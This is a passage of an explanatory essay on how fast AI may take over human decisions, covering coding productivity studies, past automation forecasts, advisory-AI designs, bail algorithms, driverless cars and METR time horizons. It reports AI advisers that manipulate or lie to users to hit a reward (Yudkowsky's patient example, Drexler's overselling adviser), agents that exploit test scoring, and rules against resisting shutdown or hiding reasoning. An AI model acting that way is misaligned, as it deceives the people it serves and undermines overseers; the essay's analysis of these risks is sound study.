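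Narayanan and Kapoor also expect poorly controlled AI to make too many mistakes to be good business. Their economic argument is the opposite of the claim that competition will force companies to drop their checks, and it holds only where the company pays for most of the mistakes.

### Fast models and slow organisations

The 2025 essay hardly discussed the possibility that AI would automate AI research, and its authors said later that year that the field was nowhere close to doing so. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take the possibility seriously and plan to measure progress toward it. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but they still think the pace of change in society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast those abilities improve.

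Their example is medicine. Some people expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly, and sceptics answer that clinical trials take years however fast AI finds new drugs. Kapoor and colleagues accept the sceptics' point but ask whether trials could be faster, for instance by moving some testing into computer simulations. They also count resistance to self-driving cars, which they describe as safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI as obstacles to progress. If regulators removed such obstacles, people would hand some decisions to AI sooner, so the essay is weak evidence that existing rules will hold for decades.

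Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. Thompson, in *The five most important debates in AI right now*, describes a July 2026 study with a similar result. Its agents "lacked the judgement to identify when a problem was adequately solved" and did not abandon unpromising approaches. The same team repeated the study in September with newer models and found much the same.

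These failures matter because a large part of a manager's job is knowing when to stop and which plan to abandon. A decision to close a factory may have no right answer even in hindsight, whereas checking whether an invoice is genuine usually does. AI may be getting better at such judgements, however. Thompson also reports that Anthropic collected cases in which a researcher had made a mistake, and asked its model Claude what to do instead. Claude's ability to suggest a better direction roughly tripled between 2024 and 2026. Because Anthropic chose cases in which the researcher had gone wrong, the results show that Claude can catch some errors of judgement, but they reveal little about how often it would make its own.

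In a debate with Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation, later than Kokotajlo's. The two disagree mainly about a "software-only singularity", in which AI finds better ways to train AI, the improved AI finds still better ways, and the loop continues for a long time on the same chips and roughly the same data. Such a loop might fit ten years of progress into six months. Erdil thinks the evidence for one is too weak to expect it within three years. Without it, companies also need more chips and data, which take time to obtain.

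Erdil's median estimate of 2040 is only fourteen years away, and Patel reports that both guests think society urgently needs a plan. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, says that slow timelines "ain't what they used to be". Erdil's estimate supports the claim that people will keep deciding for decades only if AI arrives after 2040, or if organisations wait a long time to use it once it can do the work.

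### More code, few more releases

Programming is a good test of the bottleneck argument because AI is widely used there and most of the steps leave a record. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched developers who took up an AI tool with similar developers. Autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, raised commits (saved changes to the code) by 40%. Agents that work alongside the developer brought the total increase to 140%, and agents that work alone brought it to 180%. Releases of finished software rose by only 30%.

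Much of the gain from AI coding agents disappears before software is released. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* reports that, with agents that work alongside the developer, lines of code rose by 741%, pull requests (sets of changes submitted for review) by 65% and releases by 20%. The gap between lines of code and pull requests may partly reflect AI writing longer code than people do. The gap between pull requests and releases is harder to dismiss, because that is where people review, test and approve the work.

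Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to weak links, meaning that the human steps hold back the whole chain. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero the two are like left and right shoes, where extra left shoes are useless without right ones, and a high number means that either will do. Suppose output *Y* depends on AI effort *A* and human effort *H*, both starting at 1 and counting equally. The equal weights are an assumption made here for illustration. An elasticity of 0.25 then gives

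*Y* = 1 / ∛(1/(2*A*³) + 1/(2*H*³))

If AI effort rises by 180% and human effort stays the same, output rises by 24%. Unlimited AI effort would raise it by 26%, so the 180% increase achieves nearly all of the gain possible from AI alone. Doubling human effort as well would take output to about 2.3 times its original level.

As with Amdahl's law, a company can also use the same figures to see which step to remove, and Gwern would expect it to be the human review. The elasticity applies to the tools that developers have used so far, and it would rise if AI could do the reviewing.

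Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard studied more than 700,000 employees at over 700 companies up to March 2026, as UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports. After the companies introduced AI agents, they produced 30% more lines of code, but the rate at which they finished tasks and major features showed no statistically significant change. The average review time rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. Reviewers demanded changes in nearly twice the share of pull requests as before.

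In response, the companies increased the share of employees who did reviews by 14%. The slower view predicts this, at least for the first few years. But 80% of the companies also used AI for some reviewing, and AI agents already wrote 23.3% of the review comments. A company can add human reviewers this year and replace them later, once it trusts AI to do the same work.

Firing the reviewers would not remove every limit. Demirer and colleagues found a moderate rise in new apps in four large app marketplaces, but no rise in total use. People have only so many hours to spend on their phones.

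### Earlier forecasts of the same change

People have been predicting since the 1950s that machines would take over decisions. Defenders of a failed forecast often call it early, but they could say that about almost any forecast that has not come true. It is fairer to call a forecast early only if the event has since happened. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, so Simon and Newell's forecast was about thirty years early.

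In the same year, "Management in the 1980's", a *Harvard Business Review* article by Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler that popularised the term "information technology", predicted that computers and mathematical methods would take over much of the planning that middle managers did. Leavitt and Whisler also expected some of those managers to lose status and pay, top managers to do more of the creative work, and large companies to centralise again. Companies did cut layers of management in the late 1980s and 1990s. Raghuram Rajan and Julie Wulf later found that more than 300 large US companies had reduced the number of levels between the chief executive and the heads of divisions. Takeovers and foreign competition were also pushing companies to cut, so it is hard to say how much of this the computers caused. Leavitt and Whisler were roughly right about how companies would be organised but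 wrong about who would make the decisions. Managers in the 1980s mostly used computers for records, reports and calculations and still made the choices themselves.

"Man-Computer Symbiosis" (1960), by the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, describes a partnership in which people set the goals and judge the results while computers do the routine work. He thought the partnership would be temporary, because machines would eventually outdo the human brain in most of what it does. A study group for the US Air Force had estimated that machines alone would not do much militarily significant thinking before 1980. Licklider concluded that this left about five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, then added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". The 1980 estimate was much too early, but his account of the partnership still describes a good deal of office work.

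Simon went further in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), writing that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work that a man can do. They could not in 1985, and in late 2026, more than forty years later, they still cannot do all of it. His forecast was about ability. He expected people to keep working where they had a comparative advantage, so he would not have concluded that machines would run every company in 1985.

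Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in 2016 that medical schools should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that machines would be better within five years, though it might take ten. In 2025, US programmes offered a record number of places in diagnostic radiology. By then US regulators had cleared hundreds of AI programs for the field, so machines had some of the ability he predicted. Hinton told *The New York Times* that year that he had meant only the analysis of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. But his advice to medical schools wrongly assumed that a machine that reads scans well makes radiologists unnecessary. Radiologists also carry out procedures, advise other doctors and take responsibility for the diagnosis.

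Driverless cars have the longest list of missed dates.

| Who and when | The forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, 2012 | Ordinary people will be able to use self-driving cars within five years | Google's former car project, Waymo, opened driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020 |
| Ford, 2016 | A car without a steering wheel or pedals will carry paying passengers by 2021 | Ford did not launch one; its self-driving partner, Argo AI, shut down in 2022 |
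| John Zimmer, Lyft, 2016 | Most Lyft rides will be in autonomous cars within five years | Human drivers still provided nearly all of them in 2021 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis will be on the road in 2020 | Tesla began a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat |

Brin's prediction was about three years early. Ford, Lyft and Tesla were wrong about how many driverless cars there would be and how fast they would spread, though their predictions might yet prove to have been early. By early 2026 Waymo provided more than 400,000 rides a week in several US metropolitan areas with nobody in the driver's seat. In late 2026 robotaxis are an ordinary business in some cities, but most places have none and nearly all cars still have a human driver. The German engineer Ernst Dickmanns had a van driving itself along an empty motorway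 in the 1980s, so getting from invention to a public service took more than thirty years.

Where robotaxis do operate, nobody approves a turn before the car makes it. Waymo's remote staff can give guidance when a car signals that a situation is unclear, but the car still does the driving. Driverless service was introduced one district at a time, after a long period with a safety driver behind the wheel, and delegation may well spread the same way elsewhere.

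The list does not show how often such forecasts fail in general, because people remember the embarrassing ones more than the correct ones. Operators once ran lifts, and bank staff once considered every loan. Machines took over many of those decisions with little argument, and few people now look up who predicted it.

### The reply from those who expect a fast handover

People who expect a faster change reply that radiology programs and driving systems were narrow. A hospital that bought software for detecting pneumonia still needed somebody to check the rest of the scan, write the report and talk to the surgeon. A general-purpose model might do several of those jobs without a separate invention for each. Narrowness explains much of Hinton's mistaken forecast but not Simon's, since Simon was predicting machines that could do anything. Today's forecasters have years of measurements of general-purpose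 systems, which Simon lacked, but they still have to guess how far progress on the tasks they can measure will carry over to other tasks.

They also point out that many recent forecasts have underestimated how fast AI would improve. In 2021 the Berkeley statistician Jacob Steinhardt arranged for professional forecasters to predict the best AI score on a set of competition mathematics problems a year later. They expected about 13%, and the result was about 50%. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, experienced forecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

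These misses are a good reason to distrust anyone who says that AI will be unable to do something for decades. They are weaker evidence about delegation, because they concern problems whose answers people can check, and Kapoor and colleagues agree that AI has improved quickly on those. Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions show the same difference. The AI as Normal Technology newsletter, which argues against him in this debate, calls his forecasts of the technology "eerily accurate" but says that his forecasts of its social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction. Kokotajlo conceded that the social forecasts were mostly wrong in this way.

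A harder challenge for the slower view is that capable AI could do much of the work needed to bring AI into use. It could connect the payment software to the bank, write the documents for the auditor and retrain the staff. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many of the remaining obstacles are outside the technology, but they acknowledge that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. New companies could also avoid having to reorganise. A start-up with three employees and a hundred AI agents has no finance director to persuade or signature rule to rewrite, though it still needs a bank that will accept the agents' payments, and its customers can still sue.

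## Whether machines ought to be allowed to decide

Someone can expect AI to approve most loans by 2030 and still think banks should not let it. People who expect loan officers to keep the job for decades may consider that a waste, because they believe software would turn away fewer applicants who would have repaid.

### Decisions that need a person

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning the user's sentences into questions. His secretary, who had watched him write it, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it alone. Some psychiatrists thought such a program might one day treat several hundred patients an hour. Weizenbaum was appalled. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that computers ought not to do certain things, even if they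 can.

Joseph Weizenbaum objected to putting a computer in any role that depends on respect, understanding and love between people. One of his examples was judging. John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, had asked what a judge knows that nobody could tell a computer, and Weizenbaum found the question obscene. He thought that only someone who has lived a human life among other people should pass judgement on a person, so making the program more accurate would not meet his objection.

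Some of his other arguments depend more on the state of the technology. He wrote that since nobody knew how to make computers wise, they should not yet be given tasks that need wisdom. He also worried that nobody understood the largest military programs any more, because so many programmers had patched them. An officer could then, he feared, blame the computer for a decision, and no one would have to answer for it.

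Weizenbaum's rule disadvantages people who can't get help from a person. Someone who has to wait six months for a therapist may prefer a program to no help in the meantime.

### Designs for an AI that only advises

Holden Karnofsky's tool AI, the proposal modelled on Google Maps, came from a different worry about the harm a very capable AI might do in pursuit of a badly chosen goal. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) put the chance of disaster above 90% if a team released a vastly superhuman AI to act on a goal the team had carefully designed to be safe. He preferred a tool that displays its plan without carrying it out, which he thought nearly all existing software could do. Such a tool might misread a question and rank a poor option first, but it would have no motive to trick anyone.

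He did not want people to check everything for ever. He would let a tool that needed to collect data skip a particular human review once experience had shown that the step worked as intended.

Karnofsky was criticising the Singularity Institute. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that the phrase "display the plan" hides most of the difficulty. IBM's Deep Blue could show a chess player its best move, but the reason for the move was a tree of billions of positions. If an AI proposes a DNA sequence that will cure cancer, its user may have to take the explanation on trust.

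A programmer might try to fix this by rewarding the AI when the user's beliefs about a plan turn out to be true. The AI could then earn the reward by changing what happens to match those beliefs. In an example that Yudkowsky took from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the AI replies that death is certain. The patient despairs and dies, which makes the forecast accurate and gets rid of the disease at no expense. Rewarding the AI for good outcomes instead would give it a reason to lie whenever a lie led the patient to a better result.

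Later designs try to remove the adviser's incentive to influence the person it advises. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed building advanced AI as a large collection of services, each with a bounded task such as translating a text or designing a circuit, instead of as one agent with broad goals. He distinguished two objectives that a developer might give a service that offers advice. Let *q* be the chance that a manager follows a plan, and *V* the plan's value if she does, with doing nothing worth zero. An adviser optimised for results maximises *qV*, and it can raise *q* by exaggerating the benefits. If it is instead optimised for results on the assumption that she follows the plan, it maximises *V* and gains nothing from persuading her.

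Suppose replacing a company's accounting software would save €10,000 a year, and a smaller change would save €6,000. If the adviser describes both honestly, the manager has a 40% chance of agreeing to the replacement and a 90% chance of agreeing to the smaller change. The adviser that maximises *qV* values these at €4,000 and €5,400, so it recommends the smaller change or oversells the larger one. The adviser that maximises *V* recommends the larger change, because *V* does not depend on whether she accepts.

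Drexler saw that the market could undo this. If customers choose the adviser whose answers they like best, developers will optimise for appeal, much as some news sites do. He also did not want to limit machines to advice everywhere, and expected them to take over fast, tactical decisions such as aiming missiles and trading shares while people kept the strategic ones. Strategic decisions usually leave time to think, and an AI that can make excellent decisions can also offer a person excellent options. A strategy developed slowly can still include fast reactions. US planners revised their nuclear strategy over decades, for example, and it allows for an immediate counterstrike.

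Many decisions fall between aiming a missile and setting national strategy. The owner of a thousand restaurants has no time to tell each cook exactly what to do, so she gives her managers broad aims instead. A company that runs thousands of AI services may give them broad aims for the same reason, and Drexler's services would then become more like the agents he wanted to avoid.

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, and his colleagues have proposed an ambitious design for an AI that only advises. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of an AI in the ways they fear most only if it had intelligence, goals and the ability to act. The proposed "Scientist AI" would have intelligence, but no goals and very little ability to act. One part would generate theories that explain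 the available data. The other would use those theories to estimate the probability that a given answer to a question is true.

Given those theories, every question would have one correct probability, and training would push the system towards it. A perfectly trained system therefore could not choose an answer for its effect on the reader. The team acknowledges that a real neural network will only come close. They also suggest asking for predictions about an imagined world where the AI doesn't exist or has no influence. In Yudkowsky's example, the system would estimate the patient's chance of survival as if the patient would never see the estimate, so it could not make the forecast come true by causing despair.

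LawZero, a nonprofit whose research Bengio leads, published a mathematical argument for the design in July 2026. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explains that training never rewards the system for the effects of its answers on the world. To do serious harm, the system would have to give many dishonest answers that fitted together, and training does not push it to do so. The team concludes that, under stated conditions, training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous system.

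Even a perfectly honest predictor can become part of an agent. Someone could write a short program that asks it what an agent would do next to make money, carries out the answer, reports the result and asks again. Bengio and colleagues describe this danger. According to the abstract of *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), the guarantees cover the predictor but do not rule out its use inside an agent. The team proposes a technical guardrail in which another copy of the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that an answer or action will cause harm, and the system would block it if that probability exceeded a threshold set by people. But a guardrail that lets an agent's actions through thousands of times an hour, with nobody watching, is itself making delegated decisions. Bengio's team adds that technical measures won't be enough without laws and treaties.

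The economist Daron Acemoglu puts more weight on what companies set out to build. In a March 2025 article in The Japan Times, he contrasted "AI as adviser", which gives people personalised recommendations and leaves the decision to them, with "autonomous AI", which makes the decisions itself. He called the choice between them the biggest unanswered question about AI agents. Gwern would reply that competition will settle it in favour of autonomous AI.

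### Agents with limits

By 2025 companies were selling agents, and several critics asked for limits on them rather than a return to AI that only advises. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argued that the more control people give up, the greater the risks to them. Their scale runs from a model whose output has no effect on what the program does next to an agent that can write and run new code. They would rule out only the last level. Nobody can list in advance what such an agent might do. They recall that in 1980 US warning computers falsely reported a Soviet missile attack, and people caught the error by checking other systems.

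Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, instead define an AI as fully autonomous if it can develop its own objectives and no responsible person oversees it. They oppose such AI indefinitely, because some of their arguments would hold however good the technology became. Neither definition covers software that pays invoices overnight under a daily cap. Adewumi and colleagues also regard a weapon that adapts to its surroundings, but doesn't set its own goals, as a threat to humanity's existence if nobody responsible oversees it. So the level of autonomy can't be their only test.

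Microsoft has drafted rules of this kind for its own models. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reported that the company released its 37-page Humanist AI Code of Conduct on 14 September. According to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*, a model must not resist correction or shutdown, expand its own goals or hide its reasoning from reviewers. If it can finish a task only by breaking a rule, it must fail the task. The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* reported that Microsoft would count any violation as a failure, even if the model completed the task.

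The code lets models act within limits. Absolute constraints come first, such as a ban on helping with weapons capable of mass harm. The policies of the operator, the business that deploys the model, come second, and the user's preferences come third. "Human control" can therefore mean a bank's control over software that handles loan applications. The applicant may be neither the operator nor the user, and would then have to rely on the absolute constraints and the bank's policies.

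Nobody can yet say whether a model would follow the code, because Microsoft had not used the draft in training when it was published. The company asked for comments over six weeks. According to Woollacott (2026), *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, it planned a revised version for late 2026 that would guide its models from 2027. Testers could then check whether a model follows the code by giving it tasks that it can finish only by breaking a rule and counting how often it stops.

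### Formulas against experts

The case for letting machines decide predates AI agents and began with simple formulas. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared the judgements experts formed by reading a person's file with the predictions a clerk could make by putting the file's numbers into a formula. He found about twenty studies, on questions such as which students would do well and which parolees would reoffend. In all but one, the formula did at least as well as the experts.

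William Grove and colleagues (2000) repeated the comparison between experts and formulas with 136 studies of health and human behaviour. Formulas and similar mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formula was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and the experts in only 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equal. More experienced experts did not close the gap, and experts did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person. A likely reason is that a formula treats the same file the same way every time, while tiredness or a good impression can sway an interviewer.

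Grove and Meehl argued in 1996 that it is unethical to use the less accurate method when somebody's freedom or treatment depends on the result. On this view, people who insist on a human decision owe an explanation to those harmed by the extra mistakes. If a parole board is wrong in 30 cases out of 100 and a formula in 25, for example, keeping the board means five more mistakes in every hundred cases, some of which keep a harmless person in prison.

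Meehl also gave the best-known example of when to ignore a formula. A formula predicts that a professor will almost certainly go to the cinema on Friday, but the professor has just broken a leg. A person who knows about the injury should overrule the formula. But experts may also overrule a formula because they mistakenly believe they have found a similar exception.

The studies also compare predictions of an outcome a researcher chose beforehand. A formula can estimate who will reoffend, but not how many harmless people a state should be willing to detain to prevent one robbery.

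### Bail in New York

Bail decisions show how much depends on that choice. After an arrest in New York City, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. State law required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would not return to court. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained an algorithm on several hundred thousand past cases to predict that risk from the charge, the criminal record and the defendant's age.

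Judges had released almost half of the defendants whom the algorithm put in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released then missed court. In a simulation, jailing the same number of people but letting the algorithm choose them cut missed court dates by up to 24.7%. The city could instead have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing missed court dates. The researchers also reported that the city could have done this while reducing racial disparities in who went to jail.

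Nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so the simulation had to assume that jailed people would have behaved like released people with similar files. That assumption could be wrong if judges noticed something that the files left out, such as a defendant's hostile manner. To check this, Kleinberg's team compared lenient judges with stricter ones, which was possible because courts assigned cases to judges more or less by chance. The team took the defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose behaviour was on record, and had the algorithm pick more of them to jail until the overall jailing rate matched that of a stricter judge. The algorithm still did better than the stricter judges, because the people it picked were riskier than the additional people those judges had jailed.

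But a judge may have aims that the algorithm ignores. She may predict the risk correctly and still release a risky defendant who is the only carer for two children. The team tested other outcomes, including violent crime, and still found gains, but crime records cannot measure the harm to the children if their carer is detained. Rearrest figures also depend partly on where the police patrol.

The gains were simulated on the assumption that the algorithm's choice takes effect. Megan Stevenson (2018) found that when Kentucky made judges consult a risk score, releases rose slightly and then fell back as the judges returned to their old habits. Supporters of machine decisions can blame the judges, and opponents can answer that a policy has to work with real judges.

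A court might also be able to lower the risk, which the algorithm treats as fixed. Alissa Fishbane, Aurélie Ouss and Anuj Shah (2020) found that text-message reminders cut missed court dates in New York by about a fifth, so a reminder may be enough for some of the people whom an algorithm would lock up. However, their study covered people with summonses for minor offences, and the effect might differ for defendants facing jail.

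### Driverless cars

Driving is the clearest case for letting machines decide, because nearly everyone agrees on what a good result is. Waymo's researchers, led by Kristofer Kusano, compared 56.7 million miles of driving without a human driver, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. For 127 million miles, up to September 2025, the company reported around 90% fewer serious-injury crashes.

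Waymo employees did this research, and they had to adjust for the many minor crashes between human drivers that police never hear about. Insurance claims offer a partial check. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re covered 25.3 million miles and found 92% fewer injury claims against Waymo's cars than against human drivers. The two methods have different weaknesses, but both suggest that Waymo's cars are safer.

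There is much less evidence about deaths, because fatal crashes are rare. If human drivers cause *r* deaths per mile, a car that is as dangerous has an e^(−*rN*) chance of driving *N* miles without a death. This chance falls to 5% when *N* is about 3/*r*. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND used a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to calculate that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was safer than human drivers. One death would raise the requirement. Waymo's 127 million miles were less than half of the 275 million, and were driven in a few cities with mostly good weather.

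The cars in a fleet can also share a fault. In late 2025 Waymo recalled its software after its cars had repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin. Such an error can endanger more children than one careless human driver would, because every car in the fleet may make it until an engineer corrects it. The correction then reaches every car too, whereas nobody can correct all human drivers at once.

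When police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn in September 2025, they had nobody to ticket. California has since let police send a notice to the manufacturer. If the crash figures are right, though, refusing driverless cars until the law is settled would lead to more deaths, and most of the people killed would have had no say in that decision.

### The patient who cannot decide

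People who want to limit AI to giving advice assume that there is somebody to advise. An unconscious patient can't choose between treatments, so someone else, usually a relative, has to. In many countries the relative is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen.

Relatives are not very good at guessing what treatment a patient would want. David Shalowitz and colleagues (2006) combined 16 studies in which patients who could still answer said what treatment they would want in imaginary situations, and their relatives or other representatives tried to guess their answers. The guesses were right 68% of the time, compared with about 50% for tossing a coin on a yes-or-no question. Representatives whom the patients had picked did no better, nor did those who had discussed treatment with the patient beforehand. Angela Fagerlin and colleagues (2001) found that relatives' guesses often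 resemble what they would want for themselves, which is one reason for the errors.

In 2007 Shalowitz and two colleagues tried a simple rule. Doctors would give life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance that the patient would afterwards be able to reason, remember and communicate, and withhold it otherwise. Where the team could test the rule, it matched patients' wishes about as often as their relatives' predictions did. Annette Rid and David Wendler then proposed a "patient preference predictor", which would use surveys to estimate what people of the same age, sex and background want. Brian Earp and colleagues (2024) suggested training a language model on the patient's own emails, posts and past medical choices.

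Critics of the survey version say it treats a patient as a typical member of a group, which is a poor way to respect someone's own choice. A model trained on personal writing is less open to this objection, but people change their minds when they fall ill, and jokes someone made at thirty about death may reveal little about what they want at seventy. Relatives make the same mistakes, but they can notice that a patient seemed to enjoy last week's visit.

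*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025) tested how people react to such an AI. Fifteen people in Singapore, all over 40, trained an agent built on the language model GPT-4o to speak for them. Six of them could not name anyone they would trust as a proxy. The participants listed their goals and how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. In each of five scenarios, they then decided whether they would want doctors to try to restart their heart before seeing the agent's recommendation. The agent had their preferences and previous answers, but not the new choice.

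Participants agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 cases (86.7%), but that figure overstates how well it predicted their choices. In nine of the 65, the agent had recommended the opposite of what the person had just chosen, and the person then accepted its answer. The agent's answer matched the person's own choice in 56 cases (75%). A rule that ignored the person, choosing resuscitation in the two scenarios with the better outlook and refusing it in the other three, would have matched 53. So there is little sign that the agent had learned much about individuals, though 15 people are too few to rule it out.

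The nine changes of mind are harder to interpret. The agent's reasons may have helped people see what they really wanted, or the agent may have talked them out of a choice about their own death, which is the kind of influence Drexler wanted to remove from advice by design. Sim and colleagues found no agreement on what the agent should be allowed to do. Some participants wanted it to help them think, some wanted a legal proxy that would defend their wishes if the family disagreed, and others wanted a proxy whose decisions a person would have to approve.

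Many patients also don't want the most accurate guess at their wishes. Christina Puchalski and colleagues (2000) asked more than a thousand seriously ill or elderly patients whose view should count if they could no longer decide about resuscitation. More than 70% preferred to leave the decision to their family and doctor rather than have their own stated wishes followed. If a relative of one of these patients decides differently than the patient would have, that isn't necessarily an error.

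### Accuracy and the right to decide

Better evidence would bring some people on the two sides closer together. Karnofsky would relax human review as a system proved reliable, and Drexler expects officials to keep their authority partly because they can't be confident that AI will choose as they would want. Better evidence would not have moved Weizenbaum, who would have refused even a perfect machine judge. Bengio's objection is harder to test with the available data, because he worries about future agents much more capable than a Waymo car.

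The case for machine decisions has a similar limit, because accuracy is meaningful only once somebody has chosen the result to aim for. Passengers and pedestrians agree that cars should not hit people, so crash rates can nearly settle whether a person or a machine should drive. In bail, someone has to set how many days in jail are justified to prevent one missed court date, and a legislature has a better claim to do so than a software company. A supporter of the algorithm can accept this and still want it to decide which defendants to jail. The remaining disagreement is about whether a defendant is owed a person who listens, gives reasons and takes responsibility for the result. A company can pay damages for its software's mistakes, but damages are a poor substitute for telling a defendant why they were jailed.

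Experiments could test the factual part of the dispute. A city could randomly assign bail cases to judges or to an algorithm with a right of appeal, then compare missed court dates, new crimes and days in jail. For incapacitated patients, researchers could have relatives and AI predictors guess the same people's answers, then compare both with the 1% rule.

They could then tell those people how often each had been right and ask whom they would want to decide. If most still chose a relative who was wrong more often, hospitals would have a reason to follow the relative's decision, however accurate predictors became. People with nobody to name, like six of the fifteen in Singapore, would choose between an AI and a doctor or court official who has never met them.

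## How fast AI systems are becoming able to act alone

Researchers usually track AI models' progress toward doing jobs correctly without help by measuring their time horizons. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, introduced this measure in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as how long people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours.

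### Timing people, then testing models

METR first pays people to attempt the tasks, which come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes these people as skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. METR uses the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts as the task's length. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and a computer scores the results. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cases where the agent exploited the scoring instead of doing the work.

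METR then fits a logistic curve to the results. If *t* is the length of a task, *T* the 50% horizon and *b* a number for how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, the model's chance of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*T*)^*b*)

This equals one half when *t* equals *T*. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 80%. For example, if *T* is four hours and *b* is 1, the 80% horizon is one hour.

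A time horizon does not measure how long an agent can work alone or how long companies leave agents running. When an agent completes a task that takes a person two hours, it usually needs much less time. Short tasks also don't add up to a long one, so paying 3,000 invoices that take a minute each counts as a one-minute task, not a 50-hour one.

The people whom METR times also know nothing about the project beforehand, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the software would finish sooner. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the timings come from a very small and biased group of people. If they all took twice as long as they should, every horizon would be double its correct length, but the horizons would still double at the same rate, so the speed of progress is easier to trust than the number of hours.

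### From minutes to days

The table shows METR's estimates for some of the leading models.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
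| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

In January 2026 METR calculated that the longest horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, an almost fourfold increase each year. The doubling time was 131 days (about sevenfold a year) counting only models since 2023, and 89 days (seventeenfold a year) counting only those since 2024. These rates depend on the choice of tasks. When METR revised its task suite that month, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, although the model had not changed.

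The same proportional increase in time horizon is also harder to achieve at some points on the scale than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for an AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. Some of the fast growth after GPT-4 was in this easy range, but the rise from one hour to sixteen was above it and remains impressive.

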